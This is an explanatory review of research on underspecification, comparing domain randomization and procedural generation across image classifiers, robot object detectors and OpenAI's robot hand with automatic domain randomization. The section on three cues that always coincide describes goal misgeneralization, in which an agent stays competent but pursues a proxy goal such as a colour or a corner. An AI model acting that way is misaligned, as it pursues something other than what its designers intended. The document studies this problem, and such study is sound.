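# Domain randomization and procedural generation as evidence on whether varied training removes underspecification

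## Underspecification, domain randomization and procedural generation

Domain randomization and procedural generation both make a machine learning system's training more varied. In domain randomization, engineers train a system in a simulator and randomly change the simulator's appearance or physics during training. Roboticists use it to prepare software for the physical world, which no simulator copies exactly. In procedural generation, an algorithm uses random numbers to build the training environments, often video game levels, so that the system can train on thousands of them instead of one.

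Underspecification is the problem that many different solutions can do equally well in training and then behave differently elsewhere. A program trained in a single maze may have memorized a list of turns, though this is unlikely if it trained in ten thousand mazes. It is less clear whether enough variety would remove every such ambiguity, and much of the experimental evidence on that question comes from domain randomization and procedural generation.

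### Many predictors with the same score

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2020) gives the standard account of underspecification. A pipeline is the full procedure that people follow to train and validate a predictor, and it is underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance. The test examples usually follow the same distribution as the training examples, so two predictors that differ only on other kinds of input get the same test score. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem more practically, as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the pipeline enforces.

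The 2020 preprint includes a simple epidemic among its examples, and the arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early case counts then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10, so early case counts cannot distinguish the two, however many are collected. But in the textbook model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, or about 23 percent for the first pair of values and 40 percent for the second. Only data from a later stage, or outside knowledge of how long people stay infectious, would distinguish them.

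To test whether a real pipeline is underspecified, D'Amour and colleagues retrain it many times, changing only the training seed, the number that sets the network's random starting values and the order of the training data. They then run stress tests, which use inputs that differ from the training data in some way that matters in practice. If the retrained predictors agree on the ordinary test but vary on the stress test, the pipeline has left the behavior measured by the stress test to chance.

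In one such experiment, D'Amour and Heller trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The preprint reports that the copies' accuracy varied by about 0.1 percentage point on ordinary test photographs but by 2.4 points on pixelated versions. A copy's accuracy on one kind of corruption was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on another. Much more data did not remove the problem. They report a similar pattern in larger models that had first trained on 300 million images, with the seed changed only at the final stage. The seed also affected how well a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease performed on images from a type of camera absent from its training.

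Scatter between seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but agreement is weak evidence against it. A model and its training method tend to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. If this tendency, called inductive bias, is strong, it could lead every seed to the same wrong solution.

Some of the scatter between runs can be noise from a small test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with the same recipe on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But runs that did well on half of the test images did hardly better than average on the other half, and after he allowed for sampling noise, the standard deviation in true accuracy was roughly 0.03 points. He found larger, real differences where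 training was unstable and where the test distribution differed from the training distribution. This fits the finding by D'Amour and colleagues that changing the random seed has little effect on familiar inputs but much more on unfamiliar ones.

Later work has extended the finding to other systems. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes language models that look alike in training and on familiar test sentences but vary by seed in their accuracy on unfamiliar ones. In some runs that accuracy keeps oscillating during training, which the paper attributes to competition between rules. Larger model size may reduce some of the disagreement. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did.

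*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) is the most direct test of whether broader data help. The researchers adapted a speech recognition model with six training seeds on 460 hours of clean recordings. Across seeds, the word error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out speech from the same corpus and by 8.57 points on a different corpus, and the seed that did best on the first did worst on the second. They also compared how much the seed and the degree of audio compression affected gaps in accuracy between groups of speakers. At 460 hours, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons. With 960 hours of more varied speech, that fell to 6 of 30, so the larger, more diverse set reduced the seed's effect without removing it. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had, if anything, made the seed matter more. But when the researchers tried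 to separate variety from quantity, neither had a statistically significant effect, so the study does not establish that variety was responsible for the reduction.

Other researchers try to use the ambiguity. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models and constrain them to compute different functions. This brings out predictive features that ordinary training ignores. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) proposes learning several functions that all fit the training data, then choosing among them with a few labeled examples from the setting where the model will be used. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes the smallest stress test that decides between two candidate models. In the last two papers, the information used to choose between models comes from outside the original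 training data, as it would have to in the epidemic.

### Policies, rewards and levels

Much of the research on varied training concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent chooses actions based on what it observes, using a rule called a policy, which here is usually a neural network. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and the sum of the rewards over one attempt, or episode, is the return. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return. Two policies that earn the same return in training are therefore equally good as measured by reward, even if they would act differently elsewhere.

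A level is one concrete environment, such as one maze or one setting of a simulator. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a collection of levels by means of a variable c, which they call the context. It may be a seed, an identification number or a list of parameters. It determines the level, and it stays the same until the episode ends. The training distribution p(c) gives the probability of meeting each level, and the objective of training is the average return over it:

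R(π) = E[ R(π, c) ], with c drawn from p(c),

where π is the policy and R(π, c) its expected return on level c.

The usual measure of success is the generalization gap, the return on training levels minus the return on unseen levels. Kirk and colleagues warn against relying on it alone, since a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Also, when the unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, they share whatever the generator holds constant, so a gap of zero gives no information about what the agent would do if one of those constants changed.

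### Two ways of drawing levels

In domain randomization, engineers set a range for each of several simulator parameters, such as friction, the mass of a part, the color of a table or the position of a camera. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes a common form in which the program picks each parameter's value uniformly at random from its range at the start of every episode, and the agent trains in the resulting simulator. The randomization may change almost anything about the task except the reward function and the discount factor (the rate at which later rewards count for less).

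Domain randomization is usually meant for sim-to-real transfer, in which a system trained in simulation is used in the physical world. The transfer is zero-shot if no further training follows. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states the assumption behind this approach: if φ stands for all the factors that differ between domains, the training distribution of φ must give the real world a probability above zero. The real world is then one more variation for the policy to handle. This assumption is demanding because φ must include every factor that differs. A factor that no one thought to list has a single value throughout training, so a world in which it has another value lies outside the distribution, however wide the other ranges are.

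In domain randomization, people choose the distribution of training environments. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) report in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* that this choice strongly affects how well policies perform on real robots, and that earlier work had tuned the distribution by hand. Some methods adjust the distribution during learning, and others let an adversary pick difficult settings. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) calls these adaptive and adversarial randomization, and calls the plain form static. Even with adaptive methods, someone has to design the starting distribution.

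In procedural generation, an algorithm builds each game level from a single random number, the level seed. This seed determines everything about the level, including where the walls stand, how many enemies there are and which background appears. It is different from the training seed that D'Amour and colleagues vary, which determines the network's initial state and the order of its data. Game researchers often train an agent on a limited set of level seeds, such as a few hundred, and test it on new ones.

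Domain randomization gives users more control than a pure level generator does. They can widen the range for friction and leave the other parameters unchanged, while users of a generator can choose only how many seeds to train on, unless the programmer has exposed its internal settings. Kirk and colleagues consider this lack of control a serious drawback for research because it prevents anyone from measuring generalization along one chosen factor, and they recommend environments that combine generated content with adjustable settings. It is also harder to see what stays constant in a generator. Domain randomization has a list of the parameters that vary, but a generator's constants are in its code, where a designer may have put them for convenience without considering what an agent could learn from them.

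Domain randomization and procedural generation are mathematically the same. Each defines a set of possible levels and a distribution p(c) over them, and training samples from that distribution. Kirk and colleagues note that one can regard procedural generation as a form of domain randomization. Drawing more samples covers more of the distribution and makes individual levels harder to memorize, but it never produces a level with zero probability under p(c).

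Researchers also choose what to vary based on how easy it is to change. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, such as the arrangement of objects, and 29 vary what the agent observes. Only 19 vary the dynamics and 20 vary the reward, and none varies the reward alone.

### Three cues that always coincide

In an invented example, an agent is in a room with a key, a cup, a ball and a book, one in each of the four corners. The agent may walk to one corner, and it earns a reward of 1 if it finds the key there and 0 otherwise. In every training level, the key is yellow and lies in the north-east corner, and the other objects are red, green and blue.

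Three policies now earn a perfect score. One goes to the key, as the designer intended, another goes to whatever is yellow, and the third goes to the north-east corner. The last two pursue proxy goals, which require almost the same behavior as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere.

If the designer shuffles the objects' positions from level to level but leaves their colors alone, the policy that heads for the north-east corner finds the key only a quarter of the time, and training will penalize it. The other two policies still score perfectly. To distinguish them, the designer must also shuffle the colors, so that the yellow object is sometimes the cup.

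| Average reward of a policy that goes to… | Key always yellow, always north-east | Places shuffled | Places and colors shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| the key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the yellow object | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| the north-east corner | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With a thousand corners instead of four, the only change to the middle column would be that 1/4 becomes 1/1000. On every level with a yellow key, the policy that goes to the key and the policy that goes to yellow walk to the same spot, so their returns are equal on each level and on average. Their returns differ only on distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal loses reward. For example, on a level with a blue key and a yellow cup, the policy that goes to yellow earns 0 when it could have earned 1. This shortfall from the best possible return is the policy's regret on that level. Without distinguishing levels, inductive bias determines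 which policy emerges.

A feature also has to change independently of the others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a simulator that varies either friction or gravity during training while keeping the other at its normal value. The agent sees many values of each but never low friction and low gravity together, which makes that combination much harder for it. In what follows, a feature is varied if it changes independently of the others during training, and unvaried otherwise.

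One view is that varied training removes underspecification. A shortcut that works in one room tends to fail in another, so as the number of levels grows, the intended solution may become the only one that is simple enough to learn and still performs well across them. If so, broad variation in layout or texture should make an agent less dependent even on cues that nobody varied. Another view is that underspecification remains in the features that don't vary, because variation eliminates policies that fail on some level in the distribution but has no reliable effect on which of the remaining policies the agent learns. The best-known case supporting this second view is CoinRun, a game whose generator produced endless new levels but always put the coin at the far end.

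The table shows that the reward cannot distinguish the key from the color while the two coincide, and formal arguments make this point more general. It does not show which of the two a real network would learn, or whether practice in many different rooms would shift the network's inductive bias toward the key. Answering these questions requires experiments that vary one set of features, hold another fixed, and then change the fixed ones to see what the agent was relying on.

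Such a test can reveal a capability failure, in which the agent no longer acts competently. In the example, it runs into walls and never reaches a corner. The test can also reveal a goal failure, known as goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal. In the example, it walks straight to the yellow cup.

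## An object detector trained on random textures

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained neural networks to locate objects on a table from a single camera image so that a robot arm could pick them up. The training images came from a simulator and were not meant to look realistic, yet the networks worked on photographs of a real table. Sadeghi and Levine had already used randomized simulation to train a drone that flew through real hallways, but avoiding walls takes less precision than grasping, and most of their roughly 200 textures were realistic.

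The network receives one 224-by-224-pixel image and outputs three coordinates for the object's position. Training is supervised because the simulator records where it placed the object, which gives the correct position for every image. Training reduces the squared distance between that position and the network's estimate. The researchers trained detectors for eight simple shapes, including a cone, a cube and a pyramid.

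### What the simulator varied

For every training image, the simulator picked new random values for:

- the number of distractors (from 0 to 10 other objects on the table, which the network must ignore) and their shapes
- the position and texture of every object on the table
- the textures of the table, the floor, the robot and the distant background
- the camera's position within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, its viewing angle by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) and its field of view by up to 5 percent
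- the number of lights, and their positions, directions and highlights
- the type and amount of random noise in the image

Each texture was a random color, a gradient between two random colors, or a checker pattern of two random colors. The target object also got a random texture, so only its shape and size identified it.

The table's height never changed. A single uncalibrated camera gives little information about distance, and fixing the height effectively reduced the task to finding a position on a flat surface. The same fast, simple renderer drew all the images. The simulated floor had no clutter, although cables and tape lay on the real one. This difference did no harm, perhaps because the floor's texture varied so much that the network learned to ignore the floor.

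### Accuracy on a real table

Tobin and colleagues took 480 webcam photographs, 60 for each shape, without controlling the lighting. In a third of them the object was alone on the table, in another third there were distractors, and in the rest another object partly hid the target. Depending on the shape, the average error was 0.7 to 1.3 cm when the object was alone, 0.6 to 1.9 cm with distractors and 0.9 to 3.2 cm when it was partly hidden. They summarize the accuracy as about 1.5 cm.

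On simulated images the error was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, and the researchers describe the difference between this and the error on real images as overfitting to the simulator. They also tried several training settings in each experiment and reported only the best network. This matters for underspecification because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with nearly identical scores on familiar images can differ on unfamiliar ones. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a detector that transfers, but it doesn't show how much detectors that perform equally well in simulation would vary on the real table.

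To test grasping, the researchers connected two of their most accurate detectors to standard motion-planning software on a Fetch robot. The robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. With another detector, trained to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, the robot grasped the can in 9 of 10 attempts when the distractors were food packages that were not in the detector's training data. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, later randomized both appearance and physics to train a robot hand.

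### Removing one kind of variation at a time

Tobin and colleagues tested which kinds of variation mattered by removing them one at a time and retraining on 20,000 images. The table gives the average error in centimeters on real photographs.

| Training | Object alone | With distractors | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| No image noise | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| No camera randomization | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
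| No distractors | 1.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

Image noise made almost no difference to accuracy. Camera randomization improved it by 0.5 to 0.7 cm. The real camera stayed in one place throughout the test, so the benefit probably came from tolerating a small mismatch between the real and simulated camera positions.

Removing the distractors from the training images had by far the largest effect. The error hardly changed when the object was alone, but it quadrupled when other objects were present. This resembles the yellow key example. If every training image has only one object on the table, a network that finds the cube and one that finds whatever is on the table give the same answers, however much the textures vary. The researchers did not examine what the failing detector responded to, and the errors may simply have come from unfamiliar clutter. Either way, training on 20,000 randomly textured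 scenes did not make the detector ignore other objects.

In a separate test, the researchers used 10,000 training images but limited the number of different textures. Accuracy became much worse with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, 10,000 images gave about the same accuracy as 1,000 images, so thousands of additional object arrangements added little without new textures. The researchers limited the lighting along with the textures, so the test does not separate their effects.

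The network did not need to start from weights trained on real photographs, although the researchers had also expected that it would. A network that started from such weights reached fairly good accuracy with only 5,000 simulated images, but with enough simulated data, one that started from random weights did nearly as well. Earlier exposure to real images therefore can't be what made the transfer possible.

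How much each kind of variation matters depends on the task. In *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018), a car detector scored 73.7 on real street photographs with full randomization and 69.0 without random textures on the cars, while removing distractors lowered the score by only about 1 percent. *Domain Randomization for Scene-Specific Car Detection and Pose Estimation* (2018) reports that removing textures hurt car detection the most, but that removing variation in the cars' shapes hurt estimates of which way they faced the most.

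### The real world as another variation

Tobin and colleagues suggest that a network trained on sufficiently varied simulations may treat reality as "just another variation." This assumes, as described earlier, that the training distribution includes the real world. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put this assumption in terms of images, saying that every real image should be one the randomized simulator could have produced.

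Real photographs almost certainly fell outside the range of the training images in the 2017 experiment, because a simple renderer working with checks and gradients cannot reproduce a photograph of a real table. The detector more likely transferred because the textures carried no information about the object's position, so the network had to rely on outlines and shading, which real photographs also contain. Varying the textures can therefore help with textures outside the training distribution, but this explanation gives no reason to expect help with a property that stayed constant during training.

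The table's height is the clearest example. On a table of known height, an object's place in the image determines its position, so a network can locate every training object correctly by relying on that height. If someone raised the table, the network could treat the change in height as a change in distance, though Tobin and colleagues did not test this.

In *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Alghonaim and Johns (2020) used the same modified network to estimate the position and orientation of simple shapes. In their main comparison of types of randomization, they tested on 110 real photographs per object, with new backgrounds and distractors. Training with random distractors reduced the position error more than training with random textures did, and using both worked best. Pasting real photographs into the background did not help nearly as much.

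Alghonaim and Johns varied the target's color by only 10 percent around its real value, and their detector missed the target when a distractor had the same color. The 2017 detectors, whose targets had random colors in training, could locate an object placed close to others of the same color. The comparison is informal because the tasks were different and Alghonaim and Johns show the failures only as examples. Still, this difference is what one would expect if a nearly constant color had become a cue. Their detector also struggled in dark or very cluttered scenes even though training had varied both lights and distractors, so varying a feature does not guarantee success across its whole range.

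The renderer is another limit, because it cannot vary effects it cannot draw. In a separate experiment with known colors and no distractors, Alghonaim and Johns compared eight levels of rendering quality, with 30,000 randomized images per level. The error across the image fell from 4.37 cm at the lowest level to 0.53 cm at the highest. Most of the improvement came from adding directional lights, which reduced the error to 1.44 cm, and better shadows also helped.

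*GS-Playground* (2026) reports a more extreme result. Its researchers trained a robot to pick up a cube in their own photorealistic simulator and in three widely used alternatives, randomizing the camera's position and the image's brightness, contrast and exposure in the same way in all four. On the real robot, the policy trained in their simulator succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and the other three policies failed every time. The researchers were comparing their own simulator with competitors, but the result suggests that adjusting brightness and contrast does not make up for a poor renderer. It is weaker evidence about random textures, which were not among the adjustments they describe.

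### Table height and clutter in a larger study

Jin and colleagues carried out a much larger test, with more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. They used a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls and pressing a bell, from 100 simulated demonstrations of each, and had no further training on the real robot. Averaging their results over the five tasks gives these success rates:

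| Varied in training | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Distractors | 8% |
| Lighting | 13% |
| Wall and table textures | 15% |
| Camera position | 21% |
| Table height | 27% |
| All five | 38% |

Varying the table height, which was constant in the 2017 experiment, helped the most, although the simulator changed it by no more than 3 cm in either direction. Moving the camera by up to 1 cm helped second most. Jin and colleagues think that such variation strengthens the link between what the robot sees and how it moves. It may also compensate for small errors in measuring the real setup, as camera randomization probably did for the object detector.

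Varying one feature during training improved the robot's performance when a different feature changed. In real scenes with distractors, the robot succeeded in 14 of 360 trials after training without randomization. Adding distractors to training raised this to 32, but varying the table's height raised it to 55, even though those training scenes contained no distractors. The robot may not have learned to ignore clutter, since a robot that reaches to the wrong height will fail in any scene, and correcting that error should raise its success everywhere. With all five kinds of variation, it succeeded in 91 of the 360 trials.

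How often the textures changed also mattered. When the simulator changed them at every step instead of once per episode, success at placing a cup on a coaster rose from about 10 to 23 percent. The researchers believe the more frequent changes stopped the model from relying on the background, which otherwise stayed constant while the robot moved.

### Random textures in 2026

Robotics researchers still use random textures, but now usually combine them with realistic materials, better rendering and vision networks pretrained on real images. Jin and colleagues drew their textures from a library of 11,000. *DemoGrasp* (2025) trains robot hands to grasp many different objects. It starts from a pretrained vision network and randomizes colors, textures, lighting, camera placement and table position.

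*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, describes a main policy, MolmoBot, that learned only from simulated demonstrations, drawn from a collection of 1.7 million. MolmoBot succeeded in 79.2 percent of 120 real-world attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The best competing policy, π0.5, succeeded in 39.2 percent after training on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. MolmoBot's training scenes combined algorithmically generated textures with ones from a library of household objects, and also had random lighting, cameras and friction. The researchers kept the pretrained vision network unchanged during training so that it would not adapt to the peculiarities of simulated images.

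More visual variety did not always help. When the researchers kept the number of demonstrations constant and increased the number of simulated environments, performance barely changed. They suggest that the pretrained vision network may already provide much of what more scenery would add. However, each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set was fairly varied.

Other groups are replacing random textures with generated images. *RoboRender* (2026) criticizes standard texture randomization for producing incoherent images that still fail to match real materials and lighting, and turns simulated scenes into photorealistic video. In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) trained car-part detectors on 200 synthetic images. On real photographs, the detectors scored 0.697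 out of 1 when trained on ordinary randomized images and 0.739 when an image generator redrew the backgrounds of half of them, guided by descriptions of the real factory scenes. They scored 0.731 with unrelated descriptions, so most of the gain did not depend on matching the factory, though each figure comes from a single training run.

Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026), in *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, found that randomized materials also consistently improved detection of real industrial parts, as did varied lighting and physically plausible object placement. All of these methods depend on what the software can produce. MolmoBot's researchers, for example, limited its training to rigid and jointed objects because they could not simulate soft materials accurately enough.

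## A robot hand trained on randomized physics

A robot hand that turns an object over has to locate it, as an object detector does, and also push it with the right force. The result of a push depends on friction, weight and the response of the motors, none of which a simulator gets exactly right. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI therefore randomized the simulator's physics as well as its images. They used a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered humanoid hand in which 20 motors pull tendons to move 24 joints. They trained a policy by reinforcement learning in simulation alone, and it then controlled the real hand with no further training.

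In each trial, a block lay on the palm and the policy received a random target orientation. Once the hand had turned the block to within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the policy received a new target. The trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets in a row. During training, the policy earned reward for turning the block closer to the target, with a bonus for reaching it and a large penalty for dropping the block. Because the target kept changing and was given as an input, the policy probably had little room to learn a proxy goal. The expected failures are therefore capability failures, such as dropping the block.

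### Randomized quantities

At the start of every episode, the simulator drew new values for:

- the size of the block, within 5 percent of its normal value
- the masses of the block and of the hand's parts, within 50 percent
- surface friction, within 30 percent
- the damping of the joints, from 0.3 to 3 times normal, and the strength of the motors' response, from 0.75 to 1.5 times
- the limits of the joints' movement, and the strength and direction of gravity

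Many of these ranges were centered on measured values. The researchers recorded the real hand moving its fingers, then adjusted 264 simulator parameters until the simulated hand moved nearly the same way.

They also added effects that the simulator lacked, including slack in the tendons, delayed and noisy motor commands, small random pushes on the block, and moments when the motion-capture system lost track of a fingertip. They varied the length of the simulator's time steps and added random noise to the positions that the policy observed. A separate network, trained on randomized images, could estimate the block's position from three cameras instead of motion capture.

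The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but Andrychowicz and colleagues did not give the sensor readings to the policy. The readings depend on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact, which would have been difficult to simulate. A policy cannot learn to rely on a signal it never receives, so leaving out a sensor is another way to deal with a feature that the simulator gets wrong.

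### Removing groups of randomizations

To find out which additions mattered, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies, leaving out some or all of the randomization for four of them. They ran each policy ten times on the real hand, alternating between policies in case the hand's condition changed. The table shows how many targets each policy reached in a row.

| Left out of training | Median | Mean | Best trial |
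|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 18.8 | 50 |
| Observation noise | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45 |
| Randomized physics parameters | 2 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Effects the simulator lacked | 2 | 3.5 | 16 |
| All randomization | 0 | 1.1 | 6 |

Leaving out the added effects hurt performance as much as leaving out the randomized friction, masses and other parameters. Varying the simulator's existing parameters widely was therefore not enough. Someone also had to notice that real tendons have slack and real commands arrive late, and write code to simulate both.

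Observation noise made less difference, perhaps because the motion-capture system is very accurate. When the policy relied on the less accurate camera estimates, leaving out the noise reduced the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

Even the full policy's results ranged from 1 to 50 targets across ten trials. Because of this spread, and because each row of the table comes from a single trained policy, small differences between rows mean little. In simulation, the full policy reached a median of 50 targets.

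The policy also needed about 100 years of simulated experience with full randomization to learn the task as well as it did in about 3 years without any.

### Automatic domain randomization

Hand-chosen ranges take a lot of work, since ranges that are too narrow do not transfer and ranges that are too wide make the task hard to learn. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, let an algorithm set them. They call the method automatic domain randomization, or ADR. It gives each parameter a range with a lower and an upper end and works as follows:

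1. At first, both ends of each range sit at the same value, which for the hand comes from calibration. Training therefore starts in a single environment.
2. The algorithm picks one parameter at random and one end of its range. It sets the parameter to exactly that value and draws all the others from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy in the resulting simulation and records how many targets the policy reaches.
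4. After 240 such results for one end, it takes their average. If the average is 20 or more, that end moves outward by a small step. If it is 10 or less, the end moves inward. Otherwise it stays where it is.

One step changes the end of the range for the cube's size by about 0.3 percent. Half of the simulations test an end of a parameter's range, while the other half draw every parameter from its range. The policy learns from both.

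Within its range, each of the d parameters follows a uniform distribution and is independent of the others. Every parameter on the list is thus varied in the sense used here, and the policy can meet low friction together with low gravity. The researchers measure the breadth of training by the entropy

H = (1/d) Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where φᵢᴸ and φᵢᴴ are the lower and upper ends for parameter i. Higher entropy means wider ranges on average.

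By the end of training on the block, the ranges had widened to 6 to 14 m/s² for gravity (the real value is 9.8), 4.6 to 6.4 cm for the block's width, and 23 to 179 grams for its mass. In 2018, the block's size had varied by only 5 percent.

Widening the ranges gradually also made learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues trained other policies on fixed ranges taken from different stages of an ADR run. All of these learned more slowly than the policy whose ranges grew, and those with wider ranges took longer.

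OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), a post accompanying the study, states that ADR "removes the need for domain knowledge." This is true only of setting the ranges. People chose which parameters to vary, how each one enters the simulator, and the thresholds of 20 and 10. For the Rubik's cube, the parameters included friction, damping, tendon stiffness, joint limits, motor delay and the spacing of contacts. ADR can widen the range of any parameter on the list, but it cannot add new ones.

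It also never checks the ranges against the real world. A range widens as long as the policy performs well in simulation and stops widening when performance drops, regardless of where the true value lies.

### Results with the block

Akkaya and colleagues first tested ADR on the block used in 2018. In simulation, they tested the policies on hand-chosen ranges that were much like the 2018 ones and that the ADR policies had not trained on. They also gave each policy ten trials on the real hand.

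| Training | Mean in simulation | Mean on real hand | Median on real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, 4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer and at larger scale | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The two policies that trained for 14 days had the same network design, training settings and computing power. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, but the ADR policy reached about five times as many targets on the real hand. Choosing between them by simulated score would therefore have selected the policy that did worse on the real hand. D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in their retrained image classifiers, although those classifiers differed only in random seed, while the two policies differed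 in training distribution.

Transfer improved steadily as the ranges widened, but the table does not separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training. The first three ADR rows are snapshots of one run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer. The longest runs also used more computing power. The comparison at 14 days avoids this problem, but it includes only one policy of each kind.

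The hand had changed between the studies. When the researchers ran the 2018 policy on it again, the mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0. They think changes to the hardware and the simulator caused the drop, and that manually chosen ranges had worked in 2018 only because people kept adjusting them to the robot. A wider distribution was more likely to include the altered hand.

### Results with the Rubik's cube

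A Rubik's cube is much harder to simulate than a block because its 26 outer pieces rub against one another and jam when a face is slightly out of line. Akkaya and colleagues modeled the pieces but only roughly matched the physics of a real cube, and relied on ADR to cover the remaining differences. Ordinary software can compute the moves that solve the puzzle, so the network only had to carry them out.

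In the test, the hand had to apply one random standard competition scramble to a solved cube, which is as hard as undoing the scramble. The full scramble takes 43 steps, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. Each policy had ten attempts.

| Policy | How the system sensed the turned faces | Mean steps completed | At least half the scramble | Full scramble |
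|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, months, widest ranges | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI reported success rates of 60 percent for simpler scrambles and 20 percent for the hardest. Those figures come from a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the hand completed half the scramble in two attempts and never completed all of it.

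The percentages are rough because each policy had only ten attempts. The best policy failed one attempt at step 42, one short of the full scramble. The researchers also kept improving the simulator, the network and the algorithm over the months of training, so ADR was not the only thing that changed. The two policies that trained for two weeks under equal conditions differed much less, and neither completed many steps.

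### Inferring the physics from memory

When image textures vary, a network can do well by ignoring them. A network controlling a robot hand cannot ignore friction or weight, because the best movement depends on them. It also cannot determine them from a single observation, since a heavy block and a light one look alike.

Each OpenAI policy contained an LSTM, a neural network with an internal state that it carries from one step to the next, which let the policy store information between observations. Most of the randomized parameters stay fixed during an episode, so the first few seconds of contact give information about the physics for the rest of it. If the block moves less than expected after a push, for example, it may be heavy, and a policy that has stored this can push harder next time. A policy without memory has to respond the same way whenever the positions look the same, whatever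 the physics.

OpenAI suggests that the network might learn to estimate friction or weight even though nobody trained it to. On this account, the network is too small to memorize a solution for every environment, and no single fixed behavior works in all of them, so the policy that earns the most reward is one that adapts. The researchers call this emergent meta-learning, meaning that the policy has learned how to learn about its current environment.

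Andrychowicz and colleagues found that two policies without memory reached medians of 3.5 and 3 targets on the real hand, compared with 13 for the policy with memory. In a simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and performed equally well. Memory therefore seems to help because the physics varies, not because the task requires it.

Akkaya and colleagues then ran 10,000 simulated trials of cube flips. The policy's first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than its later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds, and it failed most often at the beginning. They counted only the times from trials that reached 50 flips, because otherwise the hardest simulations would have dropped out early and made the policy appear to improve.

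They also interfered with the policy in the middle of a trial, in three ways:

- When they erased its memory, the next flip took longer, and then the times came down again.
- When they redrew all the physics parameters and left the memory alone, the next flips again took longer, and the policy failed more often than after losing its memory. It may have been acting on what it had stored about the old physics.
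- When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined. But the policy never did quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start.

Erasing the memory is the weakest of these tests. The policy observes positions but not speeds, so its memory may also track how the cube is moving, and losing that information could also cause a delay. Redrawing the physics is a more convincing test because it leaves the memory intact but out of date.

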